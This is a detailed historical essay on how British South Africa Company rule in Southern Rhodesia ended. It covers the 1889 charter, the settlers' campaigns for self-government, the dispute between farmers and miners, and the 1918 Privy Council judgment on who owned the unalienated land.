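# How British South Africa Company rule ended in Southern Rhodesia, 1907–1923

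## The Company, its charter and the people it governed

The British South Africa Company (the Company), based in London, governed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, from 1890 to 1923. It had a board and shareholders, and its shares were quoted on the London Stock Exchange. It also had magistrates, a police force and the power to tax. On 27 October 1922 the territory's voters chose to replace Company rule with responsible government rather than join the Union of South Africa, which four British colonies had formed in 1910. Under responsible government, ministers answerable to an elected assembly would run the colony's internal affairs, while Britain kept certain powers. The country had roughly 900,000 people, of whom 18,810 were on the voters' roll.

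Companies with royal charters had traded and conquered for European states since the seventeenth century. Britain revived them in the 1880s for a narrower purpose, which *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (Rönnbäck and Broberg, 2022) describes as outsourcing the cost of colonisation: private investors paid for governing a territory and carried the risk, and in return the Crown let them profit from whatever agreements they made with local rulers. Britain chartered the Royal Niger Company in 1886, the Imperial British East Africa Company in 1888 and the British South Africa Company in 1889. Cecil Rhodes, who had made his fortune in diamonds and sat in the parliament of the Cape Colony, founded the British South Africa Company. It was the only one of the three that received no money from the Colonial Office, according to Zimfieldguide's *The British South Africa Company*,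 a history that draws on Honest Koke's study of Rhodesian taxation.

The charter is dated 29 October 1889, and The London Gazette printed it that December, with two dukes at the head of the petitioners. According to the text reproduced in *Notes on Rhodesia*, the Company could operate north of British Bechuanaland and west of the Portuguese possessions, with no northern limit. There it could make laws, subject to approval in London, and raise police. It had to give "careful regard" to African law and custom in the courts, especially over land and inheritance, and it could not set up a trade monopoly. If it had a dispute with a chief, the Secretary of State, the British minister responsible, could decide the matter himself.

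Articles 17 and 33 of the charter mattered most in the end. Article 17, as printed in The London Gazette, required the Company to account for its public revenue and administrative spending separately from its commercial profits. Article 33 let the Crown rewrite the charter after 25 years, and every ten years after that, but only where it dealt with "administrative and public matters". On paper, the Company's government was therefore separable from its property, and the Crown could end the first without touching the second. Under Article 35, the Crown could revoke the charter outright only if the Company had substantially failed in its obligations, or was using its concessions in a way that did not advance the interests its founders had promised to serve.

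### From concession to conquest

The Company's title began with a concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele. In October 1888 he gave Charles Rudd and two other agents of Rhodes the sole right to the minerals of his kingdom in exchange for 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and £100 a month. South African History Online's *Queen Victoria of Britain approves Charter for Rhodes* (2011) recounts that he tried to renounce the concession when he discovered what it meant, and that the British government ignored him.

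The Company acquired its land concession separately. In 1891 Lobengula gave Eduard Lippert, a German financier, a hundred-year right to grant land in his kingdom. The Company bought this concession from Lippert and later relied on it to claim ownership of the land, but the empire's highest court rejected the claim in 1918.

By then the Company had already promised farms to its pioneers. In 1890 it sent about 190 of them into Mashonaland, the Shona country in the north-east, with some 500 police. It offered each pioneer 15 mining claims and a farm of about 3,000 acres instead of wages. The column raised the flag at Salisbury, now Harare, on 13 September. In 1893 Company forces invaded Matabeleland, the Ndebele country to the south-west, and Lobengula fled and died. *Europe and Africa* describes a single administration that covered everything between the Limpopo and the Zambezi from 1894.

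That administration nearly lost its charter within two years. At the end of December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the Company's Administrator, led a force that included Company police on a failed raid into the neighbouring Boer republic of the Transvaal. With the police away, the Ndebele rose in March 1896, and many Shona communities followed in June. According to Zimfieldguide, one cause was the tax of ten shillings a hut that the Company had levied since 1894. Another was the loss of land and cattle. The fighting lasted into 1897, and the Company could not win without imperial troops.

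White settlers had been asking for the vote for some time, and Rhodes had ignored them. The thesis *The political economy of Southern Rhodesia* argues that the risings changed his mind because the charter could now be revoked. By its account, he himself proposed to the Colonial Office that settlers elect members of a legislature, and officials agreed because elected members would act as a check on the Company. The argument rests partly on timing, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the settlers got their first seats when the Company was weak and London wanted someone on the spot to watch it.

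### The constitution of 1898

The *Southern Rhodesia Order in Council* (1898) divided control between the Company and Britain. The Company appointed and paid an Administrator, with the Secretary of State's approval, and he ran the country with a small executive council. Britain chose and paid a Resident Commissioner, who could attend every meeting and demand any document but had no vote. He reported to the High Commissioner, Britain's senior representative in South Africa. Britain also took direct control of the armed police as a precaution after Jameson's raid.

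The Legislative Council, which made the laws, began with four elected members and five nominated by the Company. The Administrator presided and had a vote and a second, tie-breaking vote, so the Company could count on at least six votes against four. Even if the elected members had won a vote, they would have achieved little, because only the Administrator, on the Company's instructions, could propose to raise or spend money. Laws then needed the High Commissioner's assent, and the Secretary of State could still disallow them within a year.

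The number of elected members rose to 13 by 1920, when they easily outnumbered the nominated ones. The settlers could question and embarrass an Administrator, and eventually outvote him, but they still could not dismiss him, because he answered to a board in London. Responsible government would have given the assembly that power. As early as October 1889, a writer in The Spectator observed that if white settlers in the new territory ever demanded self-government, Britain would only be following precedent by giving way.

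The Order gave Africans some real safeguards. The Council needed the Secretary of State's prior consent to place restrictions on them that did not apply equally to Europeans, except over arms, ammunition and liquor. The Company had to assign them enough land for farming and grazing, with a fair share of the water. They could buy and sell land on the same conditions as anyone else, though a magistrate had to certify that any sale or mortgage by an African owner was fair. No one could remove them from their villages or assigned land without an inquiry and the High Commissioner's approval.

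But the regulations that the acting High Commissioner issued a month later gave the Administrator and his executive council "all political power and authority" over Africans. They could appoint chiefs, divide or merge tribes and, with the High Commissioner's agreement, depose a chief and move him elsewhere. Chiefs had to help collect the hut tax and supply men to put down rebellion. The same regulations defined the reserves, the areas set aside for African settlement only, as "the property of the British South Africa Company". Officials then took the Company's ownership for granted, though the court would later deny it. Every safeguard depended on a British official choosing to use it. Africans had no representative on the Council to press that official to act, and almost none of them could vote in its elections.

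### Who could vote

The franchise had no formal colour bar. Under the proclamation of November 1898 a man of 21 or over could register if he was a British subject or swore allegiance, and if he met one of these conditions:

- he had occupied a building worth at least £75, counting any land that went with it, for six months;
- he owned a registered mining claim;
- he earned at least £50 a year in the territory.

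He also had to sign his name and write his address and occupation, and a witness had to attest that nobody had guided his hand. A share in communal land, the form in which most Africans held property, did not count towards the £75. The wage test also worked against Africans. Zimfieldguide puts the average African wage in the early 1900s at fifty shillings a month, or £30 for a man who worked all twelve months, well below the threshold.

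Rhodes had seen such a system at work in the Cape, where as prime minister he tightened the franchise in the early 1890s, also without mentioning race. LSE's *Cecil Rhodes distorted politics in South Africa long before apartheid* (2023) estimates that his reforms kept between 10,000 and 15,000 voters, most of them black or mixed-race, off a roll that held 135,457 names in 1903. Unlike the Cape, which had a substantial number of African voters, Rhodesia started with practically none. The historian Arthur Keppel-Jones, quoted by the blog plagueonbothhouses in *Blowing the Whistle on the Rhodesian Dog Whistle*, thought it almost certain that no black Rhodesian was on the roll in 1899. In 1904 there were 42 black voters, all of whom had come from the Cape to work. The same blog reports that a settler audience applauded a politician named Sauer for saying that Africans should be governed justly,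 "but with a rod of iron".

Women gained the vote in 1919 on the same terms as men. A married woman could qualify through her husband's means and education unless the marriage was polygamous, an exception that affected Africans. The change added 3,467 voters.

The 1921 census counted about 33,600 Europeans, less than 4 per cent of the population. It classed some 3,000 other people as Asian or Coloured, and officials put the African population at roughly 860,000. An official estimate for 1898–99 had given only about 414,000 Africans, but this was probably too low, since the population is unlikely to have doubled in little over twenty years. The 18,810 people on the voters' roll in 1922 made up about 2 per cent of the population, and probably fewer than a hundred of them were African.

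The electorate was about the size of a small English town's, and its members knew one another and the officials who governed them. The Company needed them because they worked the mines and farms on which its revenue depended, and because the volunteers among them had replaced most of its expensive police.

### A government that lost money

The Company had never intended to mine gold itself. Rhodes expected prospectors to find it and outside investors to pay for mining it, and the mining rules gave the Company half the shares in any company formed to work a claim. Selling those shares was meant to pay for the government. But in 1893 only two such companies reached the London market, and they brought in £116,270.

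The Company had to spend heavily before gold brought in any revenue. The pioneer column cost £87,500 and the telegraph line to Salisbury another £50,000. The police, on whom the High Commissioner had insisted, cost between £150,000 and £200,000 a year until Rhodes and Jameson cut the force from 650 men to 150. Rhodes spent £700,000 of the Company's initial £1 million capital in less than a year, and for a time only a monthly subsidy from De Beers, his diamond company, kept the Company solvent.

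Taxes covered only part of the administration's costs. Africans contributed nearly £130,000 of the £435,000 it raised in 1903–4, through taxes and customs duties. When the Company's treasurer, Francis Newton, proposed doubling the African tax from £1 to £2 a year, the Colonial Office refused, saying that Africans were already paying more than they could afford. The Company issued new shares in the same period, but this only lowered the share price. Its accounts show the administration running at a loss from 1893 to 1913, though settlers suspected it of charging commercial expenses to the public account. The Company also had an incentive to record a larger deficit, because it could then claim more in repayment later.

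By 1910, Rönnbäck and Broberg note, the Company had still not paid a dividend, and its shares, which had passed £8 in 1895, stood at around £1.5 to £2. Anyone who bought during the boom and held on had made a very bad investment. Historians have often portrayed the Company as a way for Rhodes and his circle to make money, which may be true of insiders who sold at the right moment.

The directors wanted to go on governing because they believed it protected the Company's business. A secret memorandum of April 1918, which Rönnbäck and Broberg found among the papers of the director Philip Lyttelton Gell, records the board's belief, held "for many years past", that as long as the Company administered the country, no unsympathetic government could obstruct its commercial work and no one could use the law to plunder it. Lee (1977), in *An Analysis of the Rhodesian Referendum, 1922*, explains that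 prospectors and miners had extensive rights over private farmland, which farmers wanted to curtail. A legislature that answered to farmers might well have done so, and mining was the Company's main source of revenue.

The directors assumed that the Company owned every acre it had not yet sold or granted away, and that settlement and railways would make this land valuable. Jameson, by then the Company's chairman, defended the board against dissatisfied shareholders by pointing to 100 million acres. On that view, the yearly deficits were the cost of holding the land until it rose in value, and a director could still want the charter renewed after twenty years without a dividend. The Crown would first have the opportunity to change the charter's administrative terms in October 1914.

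## The settlers' first demand for self-government, 1907–1915

The settlers were asking for a different government years before 1914. When the High Commissioner visited in October 1906, public bodies across the country asked him for an inquiry into the administration and for its revenue to be properly separated from the Company's profits. A resolution calling for representative government under the Crown also won wide support. Representative government meant an elected majority in the legislature, with appointed officials still running the departments. Settlers first demanded responsible government in 1912.

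Merchants had led campaigns against the charter in 1902, 1904 and 1906. These grew out of economic depressions and collapsed when business recovered or the Company cut mining royalties and railway rates. Farmers took the lead from 1907. The historian M. Elaine Lee, in *Rhodesian History* (1975), argues that they turned against Company government because it could not give them what they wanted without harming the mining industry. Other historians had attributed the movement to the natural wish of British colonists to rule themselves. Lee's account better explains why most of its leaders were farmers and why mining companies based in London opposed it every time.

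### The elected majority of 1907

In March 1907 Colonel Raleigh Grey, a leading figure in the Salisbury Chamber of Mines, warned H. Wilson Fox, later the Company's manager, that the country had become prosperous and no longer depended on the Company. He urged more liberal government before events forced it on the directors. In May, a week after a rival Constitutional League demanded direct rule by the Crown, Grey founded an association to campaign for representative government with the Company still in charge. More than once, he formed a moderate party that drew supporters away from a radical one.

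Several directors then spent thirteen weeks in the country. At Bulawayo on 21 October 1907 they promised to cut the Company's nominated members on the Legislative Council from seven to five, so that the seven elected members would outnumber them. The totals in the table below come from Machingaidze's *Company Rule and Agricultural Development*, a study of the Company's farming policy.

| Change | Elected seats | What the Company got in return |
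|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 7 of 15, up from 4 | A pause in the campaign against the charter, and enough votes to keep control |
| 1907, in practice from 1908 | 7 of 13 | Continued protection for its finances and its land |
| 1912, in force for the 1914 election | 12 of 20 | A chance to win back farmers after a tax revolt |

Fox later admitted that the 1907 concession went further than most settlers had asked and, because of "faulty drafting", further than the Company had intended.

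The directors had attached the condition that, until responsible government came, a new Order in Council would protect "the position of the Company in fiscal matters". The Company and the Colonial Office argued about those words until 1911, in letters that His Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Correspondence Relating to the Constitution of Southern Rhodesia* (1914). The Administrator already had the sole right to propose spending, and the Company now wanted him to be able to spend without the Council's agreement. If the Council rejected the annual budget, or voted sums that he thought insufficient or unsuitable, he would be able to use the public revenue at his discretion, with the Company's approval, and report to the High Commissioner afterwards.

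The directors had a serious argument. Most revenue was safe, because permanent laws imposed the customs duties, hut tax and licence fees, but elected members could refuse to vote money for departments they had no duty to run. An election would not settle such a dispute, because the executive did not answer to the Council. The Company's solution was to take away the elected members' only effective power. Responsible government would have solved the same problem by having the Council, which voted the money, choose the executive that spent it.

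Lewis Harcourt, the Secretary of State, refused. He held that the directors had promised to preserve the existing safeguards and had no authority to add a new one. He pointed out that an elected majority had already sat for two years without any harm that he knew of. He also expected both sides to show restraint, because a serious quarrel would raise the question of joining the Union. The Company replied that it could have nominated more members at any time and recovered its majority, so the two years proved little. Harcourt then warned that he might have to publish the correspondence. In April 1911 the Company dropped its clause, and he agreed to submit the Order without it. The elected members still could not write a budget, but they could now lawfully reject one.

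### Taxes and the Company's accounts

*Unfulfilled Promises and Desires* (Koke, 2024) connects the colony's constitutional disputes with the way it raised revenue. The settlers paid customs duties, licence fees and mining charges to the Company, which both governed the country and did business there. According to Zimfieldguide, which draws on Koke's research, they argued that if the Company owned the land and minerals, it should use the income from them to pay for the government.

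In 1908 the seven elected members used their new majority to pass a resolution asking Britain to rule on whether the Company privately owned the unalienated land, and on which receipts and expenses belonged in the public accounts. They said they could not deal properly with the budget without a ruling. Land ownership affected the budget because the Company treated land sales as commercial income. Its Lands Department collected £18,653 in 1909 and £35,422 in 1910, and African tenants also paid more than £9,000 in rent in each of those years. These sums were modest compared with taxes, but land sales would grow as more people settled in the country.

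In 1905 the Company proposed to borrow £250,000 from the public to assist agriculture, at no cost to its shareholders. Settlers liked the purpose, but some objected that the country would be paying for development that the Company owed it under the charter. The Colonial Office disallowed the loan because it would not let the Company charge a public debt to Rhodesian revenue while the Company remained responsible for the country's finances.

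Africans had a much stronger complaint than the settlers about taxation without control. In the financial year 1909–10 they paid £209,423 in taxes and fees, while the Native Department, which administered them, spent £52,640. Machingaidze argues that the Company diverted part of this money to white farming through experimental farms, technical advice, fencing loans and cattle-dipping tanks. The settlers campaigned to control all the revenue, including what Africans paid.

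### Farms open to prospectors

The farmers' main grievance was over prospectors' rights on the land they had bought. Under the mining law of 1895, a licensed prospector could search for minerals on private land, since the Company had reserved the minerals when it granted the farm. He could graze 20 draught animals there for free and take water for domestic use. He could also cut native timber if he paid the owner a price fixed by regulation. The farmer could rely on keeping the prospector off only the ground under cultivation and the land within 200 yards of an inhabited house.

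If the prospector registered a block of claims, he could bring in as many animals as he needed to work them, for a shilling a head each month. The farmer could insist on a fence around their grazing, but he had to pay half the cost. What else he had to put up with depended on his title deed:

- The Victoria Agreement title, for members of the columns that invaded Matabeleland in 1893, gave the farmer half of the Company's licence fees and rents from claims on his land.
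- Under a pioneer grant, the farmer lost any ground covered by a registered claim, without compensation, and the miner had the exclusive right to cut native timber on it.
- The permit of occupation, common after 1900 for people buying land over a long period, prohibited the sale of native wood. The farmer also needed the Company's permission to trade or let a store site.
- The Gold Belt title, available from 1905, imposed the same limits on trade and reserved all the timber and water for miners.

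The Gold Belt was the land around known gold deposits, though nobody fully defined it. In the 1890s the Company let people lease land there but not select it for farms, because most people thought farming and mining could not thrive side by side. By the early 1900s much of the best land elsewhere was taken, and the Belt had rich soil. Farmers accepted the restrictive title at first because nearby mines gave them a second income from timber, transport and trade. Once they began farming commercially, around 1906, they needed the wood and water themselves.

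The visiting directors promised in 1907 to simplify titles, provided that farmers and miners could agree. At a conference in March 1908 the miners' representatives accepted that a landowner had an inherent right to his timber, grazing and water. Miners would ask permission to graze animals, and a board would settle disputes over surplus water, but the two sides could not agree on terms for timber. Most of what they had agreed went into an amending bill later that year, which the mining members of the Council fought, especially Grey and Charles Coghlan. Coghlan was lawyer to the Rhodesia Chamber of Mines and later led the settler party that defeated the Company. The law as passed confirmed the miners' rights to wood, water and grazing on the Gold Belt, where farmers most wanted relief.

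Mining groups warned that any interference with their "title" would frighten off investors. The government ran deficits and depended on gold revenue, so it could not easily take that risk. According to Lee, the Bulawayo chamber, which mainly represented the big firms, was the most conciliatory at the conference, partly because small concessions cost its members little. The small miners, by contrast, fought every proposal, since most earned no more than the farmers and paying for water or grazing could put them out of business. The Company therefore tended to offer the farmers a reform and then weaken it when the miners protested.

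### What the Company did for farmers

The farmers said that the Company neglected them, but Machingaidze argues, with a good deal of evidence, that it supported them after 1908. The Company reduced the minimum price of land to 1s. 6d. a morgen (about two acres) and gave rebates to buyers who fenced and planted it. It reorganised the Agricultural Department under Eric Nobbs, a scientist from the Cape, and its experts visited farms and gave free advice. In 1912 the Company set up a Land Bank with £250,000 of capital. White farmers could borrow up to £2,000 over ten years at lower interest than commercial banks charged, but the bank did not lend to Africans.

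The Company also helped settler farmers obtain labour. The Private Locations Ordinance of 1908, in force from 1910, allowed no more than 40 African men on a farm of 1,500 morgen and required tenants to work for the landlord for a set number of months. It charged landlords a yearly fee for each tenant's contract, one shilling if they farmed the land themselves and five if they were absentees. The aim was to stop land companies from living on rent from African tenants while neighbouring farmers were short of workers. In September 1911 farmers demonstrated in Salisbury for more labour, and officials told Native Commissioners to raise the matter with the chiefs. Machingaidze says that, in practice, chiefs had to push their people into contract work.

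The charge of general neglect is therefore hard to sustain for the years after 1908. The complaint about mining law stands, because cheap credit did not secure farmers' water. Lee accepts that the Company was usually sympathetic to farmers' other demands in this period. But the Private Locations Ordinance counts against her view that ties to mining capital prevented the Company from satisfying farmers. The Company passed it despite opposition from landowning interests in the Chamber of Mines. It was willing to oppose mining companies as landlords because more farmers would raise the value of its own land, but restricting mining would have threatened the government's income.

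The Company spent money bringing in farmers, who were the settlers most likely to vote against it. As the policy took effect, they became a larger part of the electorate. They made up about 8 per cent of the voters' roll in 1899 and 19 per cent in 1914, when they numbered 1,824.

### What the settlers could bargain with

The Company needed settlers because its land was worth little without them. In a 1912 memorandum, Fox valued its land in Southern and Northern Rhodesia at more than £20 million, at only five shillings an acre, which was more than he could assign to its mines and railways together. But the Company had already parted with 16 million acres in the most accessible districts for almost nothing, and most of that land was undeveloped. To prove that the rest had value, it had to show that people could make a living from it.

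A settler was also valuable to the Company after he had paid for his farm. Lord Winchester, another director, complained in 1913 that a subsidiary had spent £20,000 on mining development without definite results. He thought the Company would have earned more by spending the money on improving ten farms, because each settler added to customs and railway receipts. Fox noted that Rhodesia had to compete with older colonies for immigrants with capital. Angry settlers could therefore damage the Company by discouraging new buyers, even if they stayed themselves.

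Farmers tested this dependence over a labour tax. Many Africans could pay their taxes by selling crops, so they did not need to work on white farms or in the mines. The Company relied on a Native Labour Bureau to recruit workers. Some came from Nyasaland, now Malawi, until the government there stopped the Bureau's recruiting because so many men were dying on Rhodesian mines. In December 1911 the Council made every employer pay the Bureau a shilling a month for each worker, whether or not the Bureau had supplied him. The only farming representative had opposed the measure but changed his mind.

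About 1,600 of some 4,500 employers refused to pay the tax in January 1912, and 1,800 in February. The Administrator threatened force, then reconsidered the prosecutions, and by May a request had gone to the Colonial Secretary to disallow the law. Farmers went back to paying nothing. Lee concludes that the Company learned from the revolt how far it relied on the settlers' co-operation, both for economic progress and for keeping the charter. The Company could not collect the tax from a large minority of employers who refused together, so it proposed more elected seats, with better representation for rural areas.

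### The Rhodesian League and the land scheme

During the tax revolt the Rhodesia Agricultural Union, the farmers' main organisation, entered politics for the first time. It demanded representative government under the Crown, modelled on the constitution drawn up for the Transvaal in 1905. In May 1912 a group in Bulawayo, few of them farmers, founded the Rhodesian League to end Company rule when the charter's first period expired in 1914. Members of the Agricultural Union soon joined, and most of those who signed the League's manifesto that November were farmers. Mining leaders and the press accused the League of secretly wanting to take the country into the Union of South Africa.

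The Company itself made the land question urgent in 1913, when it brought a scheme before the Legislative Council to make it easier for new settlers to acquire land, in response to the complaint that it had done too little for immigration. According to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, the scheme also contained clauses that would in effect have recognised the Company as sole owner of the unalienated land. The elected members protested that the charter gave the Company no such title and that it held the land only as a trustee for the Crown. The League and the Agricultural Union petitioned the Crown to investigate.

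Fox had already warned his colleagues in 1912 that, politically, they were running out of time to realise the value of the land. Machingaidze attributes his haste partly to settler agitation, since Britain might rule against the Company's claim. If so, the directors provoked the challenge they feared by trying to act before it came. Britain had no reason to examine the Company's title while no one raised the question, but it could hardly approve a scheme that assumed the title was valid.

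The board then disagreed about what to do. Some directors wanted to establish the title in court, while others preferred to conciliate the settlers and avoid provoking the British government. They were still arguing in January 1914 when the Colonial Office announced that it would refer the matter to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which decided it in 1918. The Company's shares fell sharply, though its chairman, Jameson, said in public that he was glad to have the matter settled.

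### The 1914 election

Directors visited Rhodesia again that January and met representatives of the farmers and miners. They agreed to enlarge the protected area around permanent buildings and to keep prospectors off fallow land as well as growing crops. This helped the candidates who argued that the country was not yet ready for self-rule.

League members stood in the election on what they called the Common Platform but won only one seat. John McChlery gained it, at Marandellas, on a petition after the original count had put his opponent ahead by four votes. Lee attributes the defeat partly to the movement's narrow appeal but largely to pressure from the Company and mining interests. The vote was closer, with 2,140 of the 5,057 effective votes (42 per cent) going to ending Company rule. Responsible government attracted 1,883 (37 per cent), so a few opponents of the Company wanted something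 else in its place.

The extra seats did not help the farmers much. Mining interests remained over-represented in the new Council, and in May 1914 its members weakened the protection that the directors had agreed to in January. The farmers had negotiated two settlements with the miners, in 1908 and 1914, and the Council had cut back both.

### The supplemental charter

Before the election, on 27 December 1913, the Colonial Office had asked the Crown's law officers how to interpret Article 33, the charter's revision clause. They advised in March 1914 that the Crown could not shorten or vary the ten-year periods between revisions, so if it left the Company in office on 29 October 1914, it would have no right to change the arrangement until October 1924. Their advice appears in a later Colonial Office letter printed in Simon, Buckmaster and Ricketts (1914), *Opinion of the Law Officers of the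 Crown*.

The Company had won the election and kept its powers for the extra ten years. But so many people had voted against it that the Colonial Office wanted a way to end its rule earlier. This required the Company's consent, which the directors gave. They probably thought the risk was small, since the new Council supported them and Jameson had told shareholders in 1913 that most settlers found every alternative unattractive.

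The Crown issued the supplemental charter on 13 March 1915. Article 2 of the Public Record Office's *Draft Supplemental Charter*, the text that the law officers approved, allowed the Crown to establish responsible government at any time after 29 October 1914 if the Legislative Council passed a resolution asking for it. The resolution needed an absolute majority of all 20 members, or 11 votes, so an absence or abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The 12 elected members could pass it without the Company's nominees if at least 11 of them voted for it.

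The clause applied only to responsible government, with no equivalent for settlers who wanted to join the Union or come under direct Crown rule. Under Article 3, which dealt with an old financial grievance, the Company could no longer claim compensation when the Crown took over public buildings that taxpayers had wholly paid for after October 1914.

The Crown did not have to grant the request. A government spokesman told the House of Commons in June 1920 that the Crown could act "should His Majesty think fit", and that the Council had to support its resolution as well as pass it (Hansard, 1920). The settlers had gained the right to ask before 1924, but they had to win an election before they could use it.

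## The court case over who owned the land, 1914–1918

In 1908 the elected members asked for a ruling on the unalienated land, which the Company had not yet granted or sold, but the British government declined to give one. In March 1914 the Colonial Office told the Crown's law officers that ministers had changed their minds because the charter's first 25 years were nearing their end. The Company agreed to let the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, consider the question, although its directors worried that they would have to answer claims from both the Crown and the settlers.

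Harcourt, the Secretary of State, did not intend to claim the land for the Crown. Ministers had never said that the Crown owned it, and he preferred to stay neutral while the elected members' barristers argued against the Company. His officials doubted that the Crown had a strong case. The Colonial Office wrote that the war of 1893 "was not a conquest on behalf of the Crown", because Britain governed Southern Rhodesia under the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1890 and the country was therefore not British territory.

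The law officers, John Simon and Stanley Buckmaster, replied that neither of Lobengula's concessions made the Company owner of the land. They thought the Company might still have a title through occupation, but that if no private owner could prove a right, the Crown could probably declare the land its own by Order in Council. They also warned that a court choosing between rival claimants would favour the better title, so opponents with no title could not properly test the Company's claim. By the time of the hearing the Crown had given up its neutrality, and the Attorney-General asked the judges to declare that the Crown owned the land.

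### What the judges had to decide

The question came from a resolution that the Legislative Council passed on 17 April 1914, which the Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919) prints in full. It made three assertions:

1. The Company had never acquired the unalienated land as its commercial or private property. It could dispose of land only because the Crown had put it in charge of the government.
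2. If the Company did own the land, it owned it as a public asset, and its commercial side had no right to the land or the income from it.
3. When the Company stopped governing, whatever land remained would belong to the government that replaced it.

Under an Order in Council of 16 July 1914, the judges had to advise the Crown whether these contentions were "well founded". Their authority to do so came from an Act of 1833, and they had no lower court's decision to review.

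Estimates of how much land was at stake vary by more than 20 million acres. Dominion's *Rhodesia* (1921), a New Zealand newspaper report, gives 114,050 square miles, which is about 73 million acres, or roughly three-quarters of the country. The same newspaper's *An Empire Lawsuit* (1918) gives some 50 million acres, and its *Important Judgment* (November 1918) gives forty or fifty million. The estimates probably differ mainly because of the African reserves, which the judges counted as unalienated, along with land the Company used for ranching and country that no one had settled. A speaker in the House of Lords put the reserves at a little over 21 million acres, according to Hansard (1926). Subtracting them from 73 million leaves about 52 million acres, which matches another estimate from the 1920s of 81,000 square miles without the reserves.

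In June 1921 the Rhodesia Herald gave a lower figure, counting 45 million unalienated acres and a further 19.5 million in reserves. A reader quotes these numbers in a comment on Critical Legal Thinking's *Whoever owns the land, the natives do not* (2018), an essay marking the judgment's centenary. Land sales after 1918 may explain part of the difference, and the newspaper may have counted the Company's ranches as owned land.

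Britain went to war less than three weeks after the Order in Council, and the judges did not hear the case until the spring of 1918. The war probably caused most of the delay. The printed law report dates the ten days of argument to April and May 1916, but this must be a misprint, because the first day it gives, 16 April 1916, was a Sunday. Hansard (1917) records that an MP was still asking about the pending decision in November 1917.

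Harcourt told the Commons that the elected members had postponed the Company's land settlement bill while they waited (Hansard, 1914), but the Company went on selling land. When an MP asked in June 1917 about a reported sale of 80,000 acres near Umtali, the Secretary of State, Walter Long, said he saw no reason to doubt the Company's power to sell (Hansard, 1917). Every party to the case accepted that the Company's buyers received a good title. The other claimants, including the Africans who lived there, therefore could not claim any land the Company sold before the judgment.

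### The African case and who paid for it

The Aborigines' Protection Society, a London pressure group that had merged with the Anti-Slavery Society in 1909, took up the African claim. Whitehead's *The Aborigines' Protection Society and White Settlers in Rhodesia, 1889-1930* describes how the society's secretary, John Harris, travelled to Rhodesia in 1914 to collect sworn statements. He hoped to speak to leading Ndebele headmen and Lobengula's heirs, but the Company forbade him to approach any Africans. Once this became known, solicitors did not want to help him prepare the case and most missionaries avoided him.

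Harris found allies among the settler politicians, including Coghlan, but they agreed only that the Company should lose. The Society claimed the land for Africans, while the settlers wanted it for a future government they expected to control.

The Colonial Office did not want African testimony either. In May 1914 F. R. Thompson, who had helped negotiate the Rudd concession, questioned whether Lobengula had the power to grant such concessions and offered to give evidence. Harcourt wanted the court to consider only what the documents meant. Britain had already recognised or approved both concessions, and he feared that such evidence, especially from Africans, would cause endless delay.

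Leslie Scott, a senior barrister, argued the African case in London, but no African took part as a litigant or gave evidence at the hearing. Lord Sumner delivered the judgment on 29 July 1918. The only African whose evidence he cited was Lobengula's brother-in-law, Ingubugubu, and he cited it only on where Lobengula had gone after his defeat.

Sumner called the evidence for the African claim "respectable but slender". He said the war had limited what could be collected, but doubted that anyone would have found more in peacetime. He did not mention that the Company had stopped Harris from collecting evidence. He also said Africans were "perhaps unconscious of possessing" any case, which is a weak inference when the Company had prevented their representative from asking them. Their counsel wanted a further inquiry after the war, but the judges could not see what power they had to order one.

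The Society itself paid for the case. Leo Amery, a Colonial Office minister, told the Commons that it had spent about £7,000 (Hansard, 1919). The elected members' case cost about £10,000, of which up to £5,000 came from public revenue. Josiah Wedgwood, an MP, objected that Africans paid taxes into that revenue but had received nothing from it to defend their interests. The Company had refused to ask the Legislative Council to vote money for the Society's costs. The Crown had claimed the same land for itself at the hearing, but Amery replied that it already safeguarded African interests and that the Society had acted on its own responsibility.

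### Why the Lippert concession gave no title

Before the hearing, officials summed up the Company's case as "Concessions plus conquest plus occupation." The Rudd concession covered only minerals, so the Company relied on the concession it had bought from Lippert to claim the land. The Lippert concession gave its holder the exclusive right to lay out and grant farms, townships and grazing land, and to keep the rents.

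The Company's counsel argued that Lobengula had no notion of outright ownership as English lawyers understood it, so his grant of every right he did understand should count as a grant of outright ownership. Because it held both concessions, they said, the king had in effect sold his country to the Company. Sumner rejected the argument with a crude analogy. If a "savage" who could count only to ten sold ten bullocks, nobody would say that he had sold a herd of several hundred.

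The Privy Council then examined the wording of Lippert's concession, which did not let him use the land himself or take its produce. He could allot land to other people, but only in Lobengula's name, and no clause transferred any of it to Lippert. He had at most a personal contract with the king. That contract might have bound an heir to his throne, but not a power that had taken his country by force.

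The Company had not acted as though it held land under the concession. It made grants in its own name, not Lobengula's, and did not pay the yearly sum on which the rights depended. Its interpretation would also have made Lippert, a Johannesburg financier, the potential owner of the whole kingdom, including the homesteads of the king's wives and his father's grave, with every subject living there by his permission. Sumner concluded that the concession was "valueless" as a title deed. British officials had approved it, but he held that their approval could not create a title that the document did not grant.

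This is the most secure part of the judgment, because it depends on the text of a contract, which the law officers had read the same way four years earlier. The judges did not need to decide whether Lobengula had understood what he was signing. Officials had reported in 1891 that he did, a report Sumner drily called a tribute to the king's "enlightenment and acumen".

### Conquest without annexation

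The Company had a stronger argument from occupation. Its counsel said that the land had no owner after Lobengula fled. The Company took possession, sold farms in its own name and at its own prices, and spent the proceeds as it chose, all with the Crown's knowledge. Counsel argued that the Crown could not own Matabeleland or Mashonaland because Britain had never proclaimed their annexation. Since no one had a better title, possession should be enough to make the Company the owner. Counsel added that the Company had spent heavily in the belief that it owned the land, and that it would be unfair for the Crown to claim the land now.

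Sumner answered that possession proved little here. The Company governed the country for the Crown, and governments also hold public land and grant it to settlers, so its conduct fitted an administrator at least as well as an owner. The charter allowed the Company to own land but did not give it any. The Company also had no title by long possession under Roman-Dutch law, which applied in Southern Rhodesia, because it had held the land neither long enough nor in opposition to the Crown.

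The judges still had to explain how the Crown had become the owner, since they did not think it could win simply because the other claimants had failed. The Company's counsel suggested that the war of 1893 had not really been a conquest, because the Company had only restored order and stepped into a vacant place. Sumner called this "fanciful". The white forces had fought three battles, two of them against 7,000 or 8,000 men, and the Crown's own Bechuanaland Border Police had taken part. He held that, by settled constitutional practice, a conquest by a chartered company's forces was a conquest for the Crown, and that only the Crown's advisers could decide what to do with the territory.

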